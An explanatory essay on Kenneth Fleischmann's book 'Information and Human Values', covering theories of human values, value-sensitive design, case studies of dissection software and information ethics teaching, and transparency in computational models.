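# Kenneth Fleischmann's "Information and Human Values": the book, its three case studies and their use

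## The book, the three literatures it joins and its framework

*Information and Human Values* (2014) is a short academic book by Kenneth R. Fleischmann, an information scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. It examines how people's values, meaning what they consider important in life, relate to the information technology they design and use. Research on this relationship developed in fields that had little contact with one another. Psychologists measured values with questionnaires, librarians adopted them as professional commitments, and some designers of computer systems tried to build them into software. Fleischmann joins these literatures and reflects on about fifteen years of his own research.

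The book is volume 31 of Synthesis Lectures on Information Concepts, Retrieval, and Services, a Morgan & Claypool series. Schlangen (2013), in *(New Book) Information and Human Values, by Kenneth R. Fleischmann*, announced it for the publisher on 10 December 2013 as a November title. Its copyright date is 2014, so both years appear in citations. It has 83 pages of text, including eleven pages of references. Springer now sells the book under its own imprint.

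In the first chapter, Fleischmann explains what human values are and why they matter. In the second, he reviews the literatures and discusses value conflicts, in which stakeholders want different things from a design or one person's own commitments conflict over it. A stakeholder is anyone who commissions, builds, uses or is affected by a technology. The next three chapters present case studies of educational simulations, computational models and values in communication, followed by a synthesis and a research agenda. The evidence for the argument outlined in the abstract and chapter plan is in the separately published studies behind it.

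Fleischmann earned his doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in science and technology studies, the field that examines how society shapes science and technology and is shaped by them. He later became founding chair of Good Systems, an eight-year research programme at the University of Texas on what AI should and should not do (Good Systems, *'We Chose the Right Problem'*).

### What counts as a human value

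Three years before the book, Fleischmann worked on a common definition of human values with An-Shou Cheng, a colleague at the University of Maryland. Cheng and Fleischmann (2010) compared seven widely used definitions in *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values*. These definitions differ more than they appear to.

The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value in 1973 as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end-state of life, is preferable to its opposite. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also defined values as beliefs, but added that they must hold across situations, guide how people choose and judge, and be ranked relative to one another. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning, who study the design of computer systems, defined a value more broadly, as whatever a person or group considers important in life.

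Cheng and Fleischmann defined values as "guiding principles of what people consider important in life". They took the second half of this definition from Friedman, Kahn and Borning, and the idea of a guiding principle from Braithwaite and Blamey, who had defined values as principles for action.

The addition would seem to narrow what counts as a value. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, count morning tea and a walk in the woods among the things people value, alongside education and clean air. The combined definition would seem to exclude morning tea, because it guides very little. The definition also drops Schwartz's ranking, so a researcher can record that someone considers both privacy and security important without knowing which they would choose if the two conflicted. This is convenient for labelling speeches or documents, whose authors need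 not rank anything, but researchers need another source for an account of conflict between values.

### The social psychology of values

Rokeach's survey asks respondents to put 36 values in order of importance. Half are terminal values, or ultimate goals, such as freedom, equality, family security, salvation and a world at peace. The rest are instrumental values, or standards of conduct, such as being honest, obedient, imaginative or polite. The ranking let researchers compare people and groups on the same terms. The survey's weak point is its list of values. Cheng and Fleischmann report that Rokeach chose them largely by intuition after reading the literature, and that the organisational psychologist Geert Hofstede later complained that every author in the field had chosen values subjectively in this way.

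In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz tries to derive values from three requirements of human life instead of relying on intuition: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, follows from the last two, because people cannot interact smoothly or hold a group together unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others. Schwartz derives ten broad values this way, and his survey sorts 56 specific values into them.

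The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and the further apart two values lie, the more pursuing one interferes with pursuing the other. Someone who works hard for personal success, for example, will tend to neglect people who need help, but can easily pursue status at the same time. The circle has two axes. One opposes self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and the other opposes openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism, the tenth value, has elements of both self-enhancement and openness to change.

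This structure makes the theory testable in a way that a list of values is not. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should decrease steadily in both directions round the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people completed a values scale and said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition and positively with universalism and hedonism, much as he had expected from the motives behind each value.

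Samples from 67 nations support Schwartz's structure. In 18 countries, local researchers added items that they thought the survey had missed, and the analysis found no eleventh value. Schwartz writes, however, that nobody can test definitively whether a set of values is complete. The most important omission for Fleischmann's subject is privacy, which is in neither Rokeach's 36 values nor Schwartz's 56, as Cheng and Fleischmann list them.

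### The core values of librarianship

Librarians have long counted privacy among their commitments. A professional body debates and adopts these commitments, so they differ in origin from the values in a psychologist's survey. Young, in *On Ethical Assessment*, ties their history to librarians' identity as a profession. The American Library Association's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies (Old Number 40)*, from its policy manual, describes them as the foundation of modern librarianship and a guide to all professional practice.

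The list has changed. A post in the forum of the American Library Association's Social Responsibilities Round Table (SRRT) gives an older version with eleven entries: access, privacy, intellectual freedom, service, preservation, lifelong learning, professionalism, diversity, democracy, social responsibility and the public good. In January 2024 the association's council approved a list of five: access, equity, intellectual freedom and privacy, public good, and sustainability. Knox (2024), who sat on the task force responsible for the revision, reports in *Intellectual Freedom and Privacy* that ten past presidents of the association asked it to reconsider.

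This literature gives a theory of values and information technology the subject matter that general psychology left out. A database or search system can protect or damage access to information, freedom to read and the confidentiality of what one reads. IMLS, the US federal agency for museums and libraries, has accordingly used library principles as a framework for developing digital tools and services. But a list of commitments cannot measure how strongly a given librarian holds each one, or predict which will give way when, for example, a system could widen access by recording more about its users. Psychologists have instruments for measuring values, and Schwartz's circle at least offers a theory of how they conflict, but neither field has a procedure for turning a value into a working system.

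### Value-sensitive design

Friedman and her colleagues set out to provide that procedure with value-sensitive design, which they began in the 1990s. It is a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. It combines three kinds of investigation, and designers repeat and revise each in light of the others.

A conceptual investigation identifies the stakeholders, including people who do not use the system but are affected by it, and defines what a value such as trust or privacy means in that case. An empirical investigation studies the people and organisations concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. A technical investigation examines how a technology's existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, or builds new ones that support it.

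Friedman and colleagues illustrate the method with web cookies, the small files that sites store on a user's computer. The project team first divided the concept of informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used these criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over five years from 1995. Cookies had become more visible and users had gained options for refusing them. But in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither told users about the harms and benefits of accepting a particular one.

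The team next altered the Mozilla browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. A click opened a tool for managing the cookie. Trials during this work showed that users who face constant requests for consent grow numb to them and start accepting or declining by rote, so a system can satisfy the five criteria and still defeat their purpose. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. This small result shows why the investigations depend on each other, because the team found the criterion by building the software after philosophical analysis of consent had missed it.

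The method has its own gaps. Friedman and colleagues' list of values for designers includes privacy, autonomy, accountability and freedom from bias, but omits achievement, tradition and pleasure, which psychologists find people care about everywhere. The method also lacks a theory of which values will conflict. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) compare values to the threads of a spider's web, where touching one disturbs others. Schwartz's circle maps such connections between values using survey data, though it was not made with software in mind. Fleischmann's abstract describes the three literatures as complementary but typically disconnected, which is fair on these points.

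### Influence in both directions

The browser project makes it easy to see how values influence technology, since a team that cares about consent writes different software from one that does not. The claim that technology also influences values needs more argument. Friedman and colleagues hold that the properties of a technology make some values easier to realise and others harder. For example, blurring the picture on an office video link protects the privacy of the people in view, while a sharp picture lets their colleagues see who is present and what they are doing. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues develop this into an "interactional stance", in which people shape their tools and those tools shape human experience and society. They reject the idea that either technology or social forces alone drive social change.

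Saying that a tool hinders a value is a weaker claim than saying that it changes what people value, but Schwartz's work suggests a link between the two. He writes that people usually adapt to their circumstances by giving more importance to values they can readily attain and less to those they cannot. Workers whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for example, come to value self-direction more and conformity less. Power and security are exceptions, because they gain importance when circumstances block them. Schwartz also notes that people's values in turn influence many of the circumstances they end up in.

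He is writing about jobs, age and family life. If technology is another such circumstance, people who use a browser that makes refusal tedious might come to care less about consent. They might instead care more, if they feel that losing an easy way to refuse threatens their security. Both outcomes are consistent with the theory, so showing that a technology has changed its users' values requires measuring those values before and after, and comparing the users with people who did not use it.

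Fleischmann ends the book with a "values and design cycle", a scheme for studying values in information. The abstract in Schlangen's announcement gives the cycle's name and purpose but does not list its stages. Fleischmann, Shilton and colleagues say more about how values and design influence each other in a later workshop proposal, *Values as Generative Forces in Design*, which cites the book but does not use the word "cycle". They ask how values inspire and politicise the design process, and how design informs our understanding of values. They planned for participants to build mock-ups of games, wearable devices or cataloguing systems that demonstrated particular values, and then to discuss how values and value conflicts had entered the work.

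Here technology influences how people understand their values, which is a weaker claim than that it changes the values themselves. In the cookie project, for example, the designers came away with a better account of consent. The evidence for two-way influence in this weaker sense is already fairly good. Showing that technology changes what its users hold important would need the kind of before-and-after measurement just described.

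In a 2013 article in *The Information Society*, Shilton, Koepfler and Fleischmann argue that researchers conflate several things when they discuss values in technology. They distinguish three dimensions of a value's source (agency, unit and assemblage) from three attributes of the value itself (salience, intention and enactment), and they allow that the source may be a person, a system or a hybrid of the two. These six dimensions make claims about the cycle easier to state, although they are not a sequence of steps and the abstract does not mention the cycle. For example, researchers can use them to distinguish the claim that designers intended a system to protect privacy from the claim that the system does so in use.

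### Whose values?

A designer can have a precise vocabulary for values and still not know whose values to serve. In *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, Shilton (2018) treats this problem, the main objection to value-sensitive design, as one of the field's continuing controversies and connects it with the difficulty of using fixed inventories of values when people's values differ.

Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026), in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, discuss search engines, recommender systems and chatbots. They argue that value-sensitive design draws attention to values but leaves open which ones to design for, a complaint they trace through critics going back to 2007. Their opening examples show that attention to values is not a safeguard on its own, since in each case a government wanted technology to carry particular values. A Chinese technical document requires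 generative AI models to avoid content that violates "core socialist values", and a US executive order of July 2025 bars federal agencies from buying models that incorporate concepts such as systemic racism.

Defenders reply that the method has always required more than attention. Friedman and colleagues tell designers to seek out a wide range of stakeholder groups, to give an analytic or empirical reason for including those the system affects most, and to justify leaving anyone out. They also tell designers to declare their own values and those the project explicitly supports. Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD*, the current summary of the method, distinguishes both from stakeholders' values. The working definition of a value has also narrowed to emphasize ethics and morality, and the motto for hard cases is "progress, not perfection".

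This is a reasonable answer to the charge that designers covertly build in their own preferences, and an official who dictated a system's content without regard to the people affected would fail the test. It is a weaker guide to what to do when the legitimate stakeholders have been heard and disagree. Friedman and colleagues concede that how to balance competing values is not obvious. A duty to give reasons for excluding a group also does little to establish which reasons are good enough.

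Mitra and colleagues doubt that better consultation would help, because in most participatory projects the technologists still set the terms and can block proposals they dislike. Drawing on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, they want designers to leave platforms deliberately unfinished so that marginalised communities can take them over and change them. They acknowledge that this rests on a political commitment to emancipation. The dispute is over whether a design method should include such a commitment or leave it to be argued for separately. Including it answers the question of whose values count only for people who share the commitment, and communities that gain control of a platform will still disagree among themselves.

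Fleischmann's framework has the same problem, because "what people consider important" covers both admirable and ugly commitments. This is less serious for research than for design, since a researcher can report a group of programmers' values without endorsing them, while someone who builds a system has to choose among them. One way to choose is the librarians' procedure of open debate followed by a vote of the profession's council, but the result binds only librarians and doesn't satisfy all of them, as the protest of the ten past presidents showed.

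## Educational simulations and the teaching of information ethics

The book's first case study covers the teaching of school biology, medical anatomy and information ethics. Fleischmann studied dissection software that other people had built for biology and medicine, but he and his colleagues built the information ethics software themselves and used it to teach students about values.

### Frog dissection on a computer

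Schools in the United States dissected about six million animals a year in the early 2000s, according to a Humane Society figure in The Christian Science Monitor's *A second look at the biology lab*. By then several companies sold programs to supplement or replace dissection. In Digital Frog 2, one of the programs Education Week (2003) describes, students draw incisions with a computer mouse to expose the organs. On-screen instructions guide each step, and an anatomy section explains what the students have found and compares it with the human equivalent. A third section covers the frog's behaviour and environment.

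People wanted such software for different reasons. The animal rights organisation PETA promotes a later version, Digital Frog 2.5, in *Beyond Dissection*, where a pathologist presents its benefits. The National Association of Biology Teachers took a more qualified position in 2004, supporting the "wise use of animals", which could mean fewer specimens, and wanting teachers to consider how their students would react to dissection. In *Video Vivisection*, Chu describes listening to the frogs in Digital Frog 2 sing as if beside a pond on a summer evening, which a preserved specimen could not offer. Villiard, a teacher who used the program, told Education Week that she liked how it made everyone take part: "There was no sharing, there was no avoiding."

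Dissection simulations are still promoted for both practical and ethical reasons. LabXchange's *Teaching Anatomy with the 3D Frog Dissection Virtual Lab* (2026) recommends a new simulation partly because schools need no specimens, laboratory space or expensive equipment, and partly because it is more humane for students who are uncomfortable with dissection.

*Frog and Cyberfrog are friends* (Fleischmann, *Society & Animals*, 2003) examines the link between this software and the campaign against dissection. A software company and an animal advocacy group both gain when a school stops buying frogs, even if the company cares mainly about sales and the group about the frogs. They can cooperate without agreeing on whether dissection is wrong.

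Sociologists call something that allows this kind of cooperation a boundary object. Different groups use it for different ends while recognising it as the same thing. Fleischmann built on the concept in *Boundary Objects with Agency* (2006), which offers a method for studying the "design-use interface", where the people who make a technology meet the people who use it. "Agency" adds the idea that the object also affects what those people do. The concept had been central to his 2004 dissertation, for which he interviewed 61 designers and users of frog and human dissection simulations, spent 105 hours observing design laboratories, conferences and classrooms, and examined 20 simulations.

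Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, cautions against calling everything that passes between groups a boundary object. She spent a year with a team designing a museum exhibition and found that objects can also disrupt established ways of working. Digital Frog 2 arguably gave teachers and animal advocates something they could both support while also disrupting the routine of the dissection class.

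### A week in a biology class

In *Virtual dissection and physical collaboration* (2005), Fleischmann describes that disturbance. In a traditional class, students dissect in teams of two to six. One may cut while another reads out the procedure from a manual and a third looks up the anatomy in a textbook. They also share the emotional burden of the work. Digital Frog 2 puts the specimen, the manual and the textbook on one screen, so a student can do everything alone.

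Fleischmann watched a high school use the program for a week. The teacher had six classes and had to negotiate with colleagues to use eighteen computers in a laboratory, nine in a vacant classroom and six in the library. Some students therefore worked alone and others in groups of two to four. In the groups, one student usually operated the computer while the rest watched and copied the findings onto their worksheets. The teacher thought the groups slowed the work, encouraged off-topic talk and mainly benefited the student operating the computer. Neither she nor the students tried dividing the tasks, although they could easily have done so using the worksheets.

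Fleischmann concludes that software designed for one user tends to be used by one person. He attributes this to what designers, teachers and students all expected of computers, which outweighed their experience of dissection as a shared activity. He recommends designing for groups by giving students separate roles, leaving time for discussion and encouraging teams to compare findings.

The observation supports a modest version of the book's claim that technology influences values. With the program, students worked more individually and less as a team. But Fleischmann did not compare the program with one made for groups, so the week's observations cannot show whether the change came from the software, the teacher's preferences or four people having to share one mouse. They also don't show that anyone came to value teamwork less. Villiard saw the individual work as an advantage, because a student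 who has to work alone cannot leave the dissection to a partner.

### Does a simulated frog teach less?

In *Dissection and simulation* (2011), the educational theorist Norm Friesen makes a different complaint about simulated dissection, that the programs are too smooth. As he summarises the argument in *Online Dissection*, sometimes an activity flows and we hardly notice our tools, and at other times something resists or goes wrong and we have to stop and reconsider. Friesen holds that these interruptions matter for learning because they upset the learner's expectations. Interface designers aim only for flow, so they systematically remove them.

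Garnar, in *Educational Technology*, gives examples of what a student who dissects on a screen misses, such as the smell of the chemicals, the crack of the rib cage and the difficulty of removing the organs. Friesen borrows the philosopher Albert Borgmann's idea that computers present a world more brilliant and flawless than the real one. He concludes that "encumbrance and disruption" are what give dissection its educational value.

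Robert Rosenberger, a philosopher of technology, replied in *A Phenomenological Defense of Computer-Simulated Frog Dissection* (2011). He grants that software cannot reproduce the queasy experience of cutting open a frog, but denies that this is the only standard for judging it. He argues that defenders of dissection tend to assume an ideal version of it. He proposes comparing the particular advantages of simulation with those of dissection as schools actually practise it, and thinks this comparison increasingly favours simulation.

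Rosenberger drew on the work of Don Ihde, another philosopher of technology, who also wrote a response to Friesen. Friesen answered both men in *Less is more* (2011). Rosenberger returned to the argument in *Technologies of education, classrooms and chat rooms, scalpels, and screens* (2013), where he reviewed a book by Friesen.

Rosenberger is right about the comparison. A student who spends a real dissection reading the manual or looking away may get little of the disruption that Friesen prizes. Friesen's conclusion also seems too strong, since students dissect frogs partly to learn what the organs are and where they lie, and a program can teach much of that. Garnar accepts that simulations can serve some teaching goals and allows that a teacher can supply part of what the software lacks. Still, a real frog can surprise a class in ways that a simulation's programmer did not plan. The value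 of such surprises depends on the purpose of the lesson. Both philosophers argue from analyses of experience and practice, without test results comparing students who dissected with students who did not.

### Human bodies and anatomical variation

Surprise has a more definite use in medical school. The people Fleischmann interviewed about gross anatomy, the course in which medical students dissect a human body, said two of its main contributions were collaboration and exposure to normal variation. A textbook teaches a single anatomical standard, but bodies differ in fat and muscle, the position of organs, and the marks left by disease and surgery. Each team dissects one body, but instructors often encourage students to look at the others and compare findings.

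Dissection simulations tend to share this limitation. Fleischmann's example is the Visible Human Project, a set of digital images of two bodies, one male and one female, on which many simulations of human anatomy are based. Drawing on Catherine Waldby's study of the project, he reports that the male body has become the standard for most purposes, while the female body appears mainly in obstetrics and gynaecology.

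This is a clearer case of values entering a technology than the frog software, because nobody has to intend the result. A developer who wants a detailed, reliable model will reasonably reuse the best available images, and the program then presents one man's anatomy as normal. Friedman and her colleagues' list of values for designers includes freedom from bias, which would be a reason to check for this. Developers could fix the problem by adding more bodies, which is simpler than restoring the feel of a real frog. Fleischmann recommends including normal variation in simulations, partly because it would give groups of students something to discuss. He does not test whether students who learn from a standard body later make more mistakes with patients.

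### A course built around ethical cases

Fleischmann moved from studying educational software to developing it with Russell Robbins, of the University of Pittsburgh's business school, and William Wallace, a systems engineer at Rensselaer. They describe the resulting courses in *Information Ethics Education for a Multicultural World* (2011). The courses were meant to prepare information systems students for ethical problems that cross cultures.

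Fleischmann and colleagues first broadened the theories that students learned, designing undergraduate and graduate courses that added non-Western and feminist ethics to the traditional Western canon. Students also practised making decisions in simulated cases. According to the project's report to the National Science Foundation, available through Grantome, a database of research grants, students took several roles in each case and their decisions depended on one another. They therefore had to consider how a problem looked from another position and what other people had decided. A companion report on Grantome says the team later extended the software so that students could create their own cases.

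This design suits the book's account of value conflict. Students who have to decide as either the programmer or the customer in a dispute know that the other's choices will affect the outcome, so they have a reason to work out what the other person cares about. If they only read about the dispute, they could pick a side without doing so.

The researchers refined the software in courses at Maryland and Rensselaer. They also gathered data from hundreds of students at Pittsburgh and used it to teach about the relationships among values, ethical theories and decisions. For the 2011 article, Fleischmann and colleagues analysed data from four courses for recurring themes in what students had learned, and found five: the diversity of ethical theories, the relation of those theories to culture and values, understanding oneself, understanding others, and the role of ethics and culture in designing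 and using information systems.

These results are encouraging, but they closely follow the aims of the course. Students taught a wide range of ethical theories could be expected to mention learning about them. The themes show what kinds of learning took place, but not how much students changed or whether the simulated cases worked better than an ordinary discussion of the same problems.

### Measuring the effect of values teaching

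Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) later measured the effects of similar teaching at Northeastern University in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. They surveyed students before and after modules that philosophers taught within five computing courses. Each module took one or two class sessions and mainly covered the conceptual part of value-sensitive design.

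In the artificial intelligence course, for example, students debated whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They then learned to identify the stakeholders in such a system and the conflicts among their interests. In a second session they looked for sources of bias in tools such as facial recognition. For homework, each student analysed one application, such as a care robot. They listed the people it would affect directly and indirectly, the value conflicts among those people, and the worst that might happen if its use became widespread.

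Of the 431 enrolled students, 189 provided a usable pair of surveys. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last statement in the table was a check on the survey. It concerned the students' past, so the module should not have changed their answers.

| Statement, paraphrased | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
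| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to major in computer science or a related field | 3.63 | 3.71 |

All four attitudes moved in the direction the teachers hoped for, and the first three changes were statistically significant. But the check also moved by 0.08 points, as much as the statement about moral implications and slightly more than the one about other disciplines. When Kopec and colleagues compared each change with the change in the check, only two remained significant: students had become more likely to see values throughout the design process and less likely to equate what is legal with what is right. Part of the difficulty was that many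 students already agreed strongly. Before the module, 64 per cent gave the statement about moral implications the highest possible rating, so their ratings could not rise.

Students were more enthusiastic when asked about the module directly. Their average agreement was 4.13 with the claim that it had improved their ability to notice ethical implications, and 4.03 with the claim that it had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers. To check whether students were just being polite, the researchers also asked whether the module had improved their programming, and average agreement was only 2.58. This is weak evidence that the other answers were sincere, because a student who wanted to please an ethics teacher would have little reason to praise the programming instruction.

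The study also had no control group of similar students who took the same computing courses without the module, so it is hard to rule out other causes, including the effect of answering the same questions twice. Its before-and-after figures are still better evidence of change than Fleischmann's five themes. His courses were more demanding, though, and a five-point scale would miss much of what someone might learn by playing a role in a case. Neither study followed students into work to see whether they built different software, which is the outcome that matters most to value-sensitive design. Kopec and colleagues say that judging the wider benefits would require tracking students into the workplace.

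### The book as a course text

The publisher encouraged lecturers to assign *Information and Human Values*, but public syllabuses that list it are hard to find, so there is little evidence of how widely it has been taught. The courses in which Fleischmann's team developed its case software are better documented. Grantome lists Information Ethics at Maryland in spring 2010, 2011 and 2012; Ethics of Information Technology in a Multicultural World, also at Maryland, in autumn 2010; and Ethics of Modeling at Rensselaer in autumn 2010 and 2011. All of these courses were taught before the book came out.

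## Computational models: transparency, value conflicts and codes of ethics

Fleischmann devotes the book's second case study to computational models, programs that represent part of the world to predict it or to advise on a decision. He and William Wallace, his co-author on the ethics courses, developed the underlying argument from the example of a fictional pension manager called Rosemary.

### Rosemary and the expert system

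Fleischmann and Wallace (2005), in *A Covenant with Transparency*, take this example from a 1994 workshop on the ethics of modelling that Wallace had helped to organise. Rosemary has managed pension accounts for ten years and now runs the fund of a large car manufacturer. A year ago her company bought an expert system, a program that applies stored expertise to a problem and recommends actions. Each week she enters the latest economic indicators and receives its recommendations. This week all the indicators she trusts point to a long fall in the stock market, so she wants to sell some of the fund's shares. The system recommends raising shares to 90 per cent of the portfolio. She checks her figures and gets the same answer.

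Rosemary doesn't know how the system works, so she can't tell whether it has accounted for something she missed or is malfunctioning. If she follows it and the market falls, the pensioners may lose income. If she refuses and the market rises, she will have to explain why she ignored a system her employer paid for. Fleischmann and Wallace go through the four possible outcomes and explain how she could be blamed in each.

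| | System right, shares rise | System wrong, shares fall |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | She only carried out its instructions | She was incompetent to follow a flawed system |
| **She defies it** | She cost the fund its gains and may lose her job | She took a risk and happened to be right this time |

The four kinds of blame differ in seriousness. Rosemary loses some credit if she follows a system that proves right, but she could lose her job if she overrides it and is wrong. If she cares about her career, she has a reason to follow the system whatever she thinks of the market. In practice, the system's output would then determine the decision, but Rosemary would still be held accountable for it.

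The pensioners don't deal with the people who built the system. They rely on Rosemary's company, which hired the modellers and expects her to use the system. Fleischmann and Wallace therefore argue that she has the responsibility without the information she needs to exercise it. They appeal to a standard from information ethics that anyone who supplies information should supply enough for a reasonable person to decide.

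A transparent system would let Rosemary give a reason for her choice, but she still would not know where the market was going, and all four outcomes would remain possible. Having a reason would protect her only if her employer judges managers on their reasoning as well as their results.

### Three covenants

Richard Mason, a scholar of information ethics, argued in 1994 that modellers have two obligations to their clients and society, which he called covenants. The covenant with reality requires a model to represent the world accurately, and the covenant with values requires it to reflect the client's values. Fleischmann and Wallace add a covenant with transparency, because users who cannot see how a model works have to trust that its modellers have kept the other two. If the system were transparent, Rosemary could compare how it represents the economy with her own understanding and notice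 if it left out some of her data. She could also see whether it allows more risk than she would accept.

The covenant with values is hard to apply here because the client is Rosemary's employer. If the employer wants bold investments, a system that recommends them satisfies the covenant even if Rosemary and the pensioners would object. Transparency would reveal the disagreement but would not settle whose values should prevail.

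Fleischmann and Wallace recommend three means of making models transparent:

- documentation that explains in plain English how the model works;
- explicit assumptions about reality and values, which others can test;
- individual components that users can inspect, for example by following links between the parts of the model.

They distinguish transparency from user-friendliness, which can reduce transparency. A simple interface lets more people use a model while knowing less about what it does.

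In *Coupled Ethical-Epistemic Analysis in Teaching Ethics*, the philosopher Tuana (2015) supports all three covenants but points out that modellers and users are not always aware of the values involved. Her example is a debate among scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change over whether data on melting ice sheets were robust enough to use in projections of sea-level rise. Leaving the data out could lead the panel to understate how far the sea will rise, even though it looks like ordinary scientific caution. A modeller could document this decision fully and still not recognise it as an ethical one. Tuana wants philosophers and social scientists to work inside research teams to help identify such choices.

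In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) build partly on Fleischmann's studies and argue that everyone affected by a model should be able to draw meaningful conclusions about its values. They name "value contestation" as a goal for designers alongside "value legibility". By this standard, opening the system to Rosemary is only a start, because the pensioners still could not see any of it.

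### What modellers said about transparency

The 2005 argument rests on a hypothetical case. Fleischmann and Wallace (2009), in *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling*, looked for support in 14 interviews with modellers at one corporate research laboratory. They defined transparency as the capacity of a model to be clearly understood by all its stakeholders, especially its users. Their questions concerned values in general, so the modellers who talked about transparency did so unprompted, although not all of them raised it. (Transparency is nonetheless missing from the list of 16 values that Cheng and Fleischmann distilled from earlier inventories in 2010.)

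Fleischmann and Wallace sort the modellers' reasons into political, economic and legal ones. The political reasons concern the balance of power between modellers and users. One modeller resisted a proposal to turn a manual process into a black box, whose workings users cannot see, because "I don't like taking things away from people who know what they're doing." Another wanted users to understand the trade-offs well enough to make an informed decision.

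One economic reason for transparency was that a company can keep its customers' goodwill by explaining its decisions to them, and one model included a visualisation for this purpose. Another was that a transparent model lets colleagues check the company's dealmakers, who had an interest in keeping their pricing opaque because they earned commission. The company loses money if they price a deal too high or too low. The legal reason was that one project's users might have to justify their decisions in court, so they could not rely on a black box.

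The dealmakers complicate the political argument. Transparency would give Rosemary more control over her decisions, but it gives a dealmaker less, because other people can see what he is doing. Both effects may be good for the company, but they mean a modeller cannot promise every user that a more transparent model will give them more power.

Fleischmann and Wallace next trace transparency through five stages of modelling, taken from the operations researcher Thomas Willemain. In the first, problem context, modellers define the problem and should already have transparency as a goal. In the second, model structure, they work out the model conceptually and need to choose a type they can explain. One modeller favoured Bayesian models, which revise probabilities based on evidence, because they could combine data with expert knowledge in a "nice white box". In the third, model realisation, modellers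 fit the model to data and build the software. Interviewees thought users needed to follow the program's logic but not its code.

In model assessment, the modellers test the model, and anyone else involved needs to know its limitations. One modeller used a transparent model as the main model and built an opaque one to check its results. The final stage is model implementation, when the model comes into use. One modeller was sure that transparency had made users more favourable to a project, and others used transparency to explain decisions to customers or to prevent fraud.

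The modellers' view of realisation is sensible, but it weakens the 2005 claim that transparency lets people detect a malfunction. An overview of the logic could show Rosemary that the system gives little weight to the indicators she trusts, but it would not reveal a programming error that made the system misread them. She would have to test the program to find such an error, or rely on someone who had.

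Fleischmann and Wallace acknowledge that they interviewed a modest number of volunteers and that the results do not represent modellers in general. The interviews also give only the modellers' side of their relationship with users, so they are good evidence that some modellers value transparency and try to provide it, but weaker evidence that users understood the models or made better decisions with them.

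### Three laboratories

The corporate laboratory was the first of three field sites. A project description on Grantome sets out a plan to add an academic and a government laboratory, with three visits to each over a year for interviews, surveys, observation and focus groups. The researchers expected the values in a model to depend partly on the culture of the organisation and the profession that produced it.

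Fleischmann, Wallace and Grimes (2011) found in *Computational Modeling and Human Values* that modellers at the three sites showed statistically significant differences in the values they reported holding and in how often particular values came up at work. Those in the academic laboratory valued creativity more and values related to conformity less. Schwartz's circle predicts this pattern, because it places self-direction, which includes creativity, opposite conformity.

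The cause is less clear. Universities may attract people who dislike conformity, or people may come to value creativity more when their jobs allow it, as Schwartz found with workers who had freedom of choice. The study also covered only one laboratory of each type, so the survey cannot show whether academic laboratories in general differ from corporate ones or whether this academic laboratory was unusual, however many modellers responded. Fleischmann and colleagues say that generalising about types of organisation would require more sites.

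Fleischmann and Wallace (2010) also drew on the interviews at the three sites for *Value Conflicts in Computational Modeling*, which reports three conflicts that influence the success of the modelling process: timeliness against completeness, innovation against reliability, and honesty against obedience. A modeller faces the last conflict if, for example, a manager wants a result that the data do not support.

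These conflicts affect transparency too. Thorough documentation takes time that a client may prefer the modellers to spend on the model, and stating an awkward assumption may mean defying someone senior. Modellers who believe in the covenant with transparency may therefore still fail to keep it when it conflicts with other things they or their employers want.

Fleischmann and Wallace also describe conflicts between groups that influence the success of the finished model. Modellers clash with their own organisation and with clients, and clients clash with users. Rosemary's problem is a conflict between client and user, because her employer wants her to use the system and she has to answer for the results. None of these pairs includes people like the pensioners, although Fleischmann and Wallace recognise that those affected by a model have values too. Interviews in laboratories are unlikely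 to reach them, whereas a project using value-sensitive design would have to consider them.

Other evidence suggests that the people who build software may not share the values of the people it affects. *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future*, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reports Dmitry Epstein's analysis of nearly a decade of European Social Survey data. He found that software developers valued openness to change and universalism more than the general public did, and tended to reject values associated with tradition. Software developers are a broader group than computational modellers, and the finding is about their values rather than the software they build. Still, it gives clients and users a reason to check a model's assumptions instead of presuming that the modellers share their values.

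### Codes of ethics

A modeller torn between honesty and obedience might consult a professional code of ethics. The best known in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. In 2005 Fleischmann and Wallace called the 1992 version, then in force, a strong starting point, but objected that it set out modellers' duties without giving anyone else an adequate way to check whether modellers fulfilled them.

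The code relied instead on education, telling members to improve public understanding of computing and to help people in their organisations learn the principles and limitations of computer systems. Fleischmann and Wallace objected that this leaves the work to non-modellers, who may have neither the inclination nor the ability to do it. If users had to learn everything modellers know, they would hardly need modellers. By 2009 Fleischmann and Wallace wanted professional codes to include transparency as a key theme. The association has since replaced the code they criticised with a revised version, published with contributions from professionals around the world (ACM, 2018).

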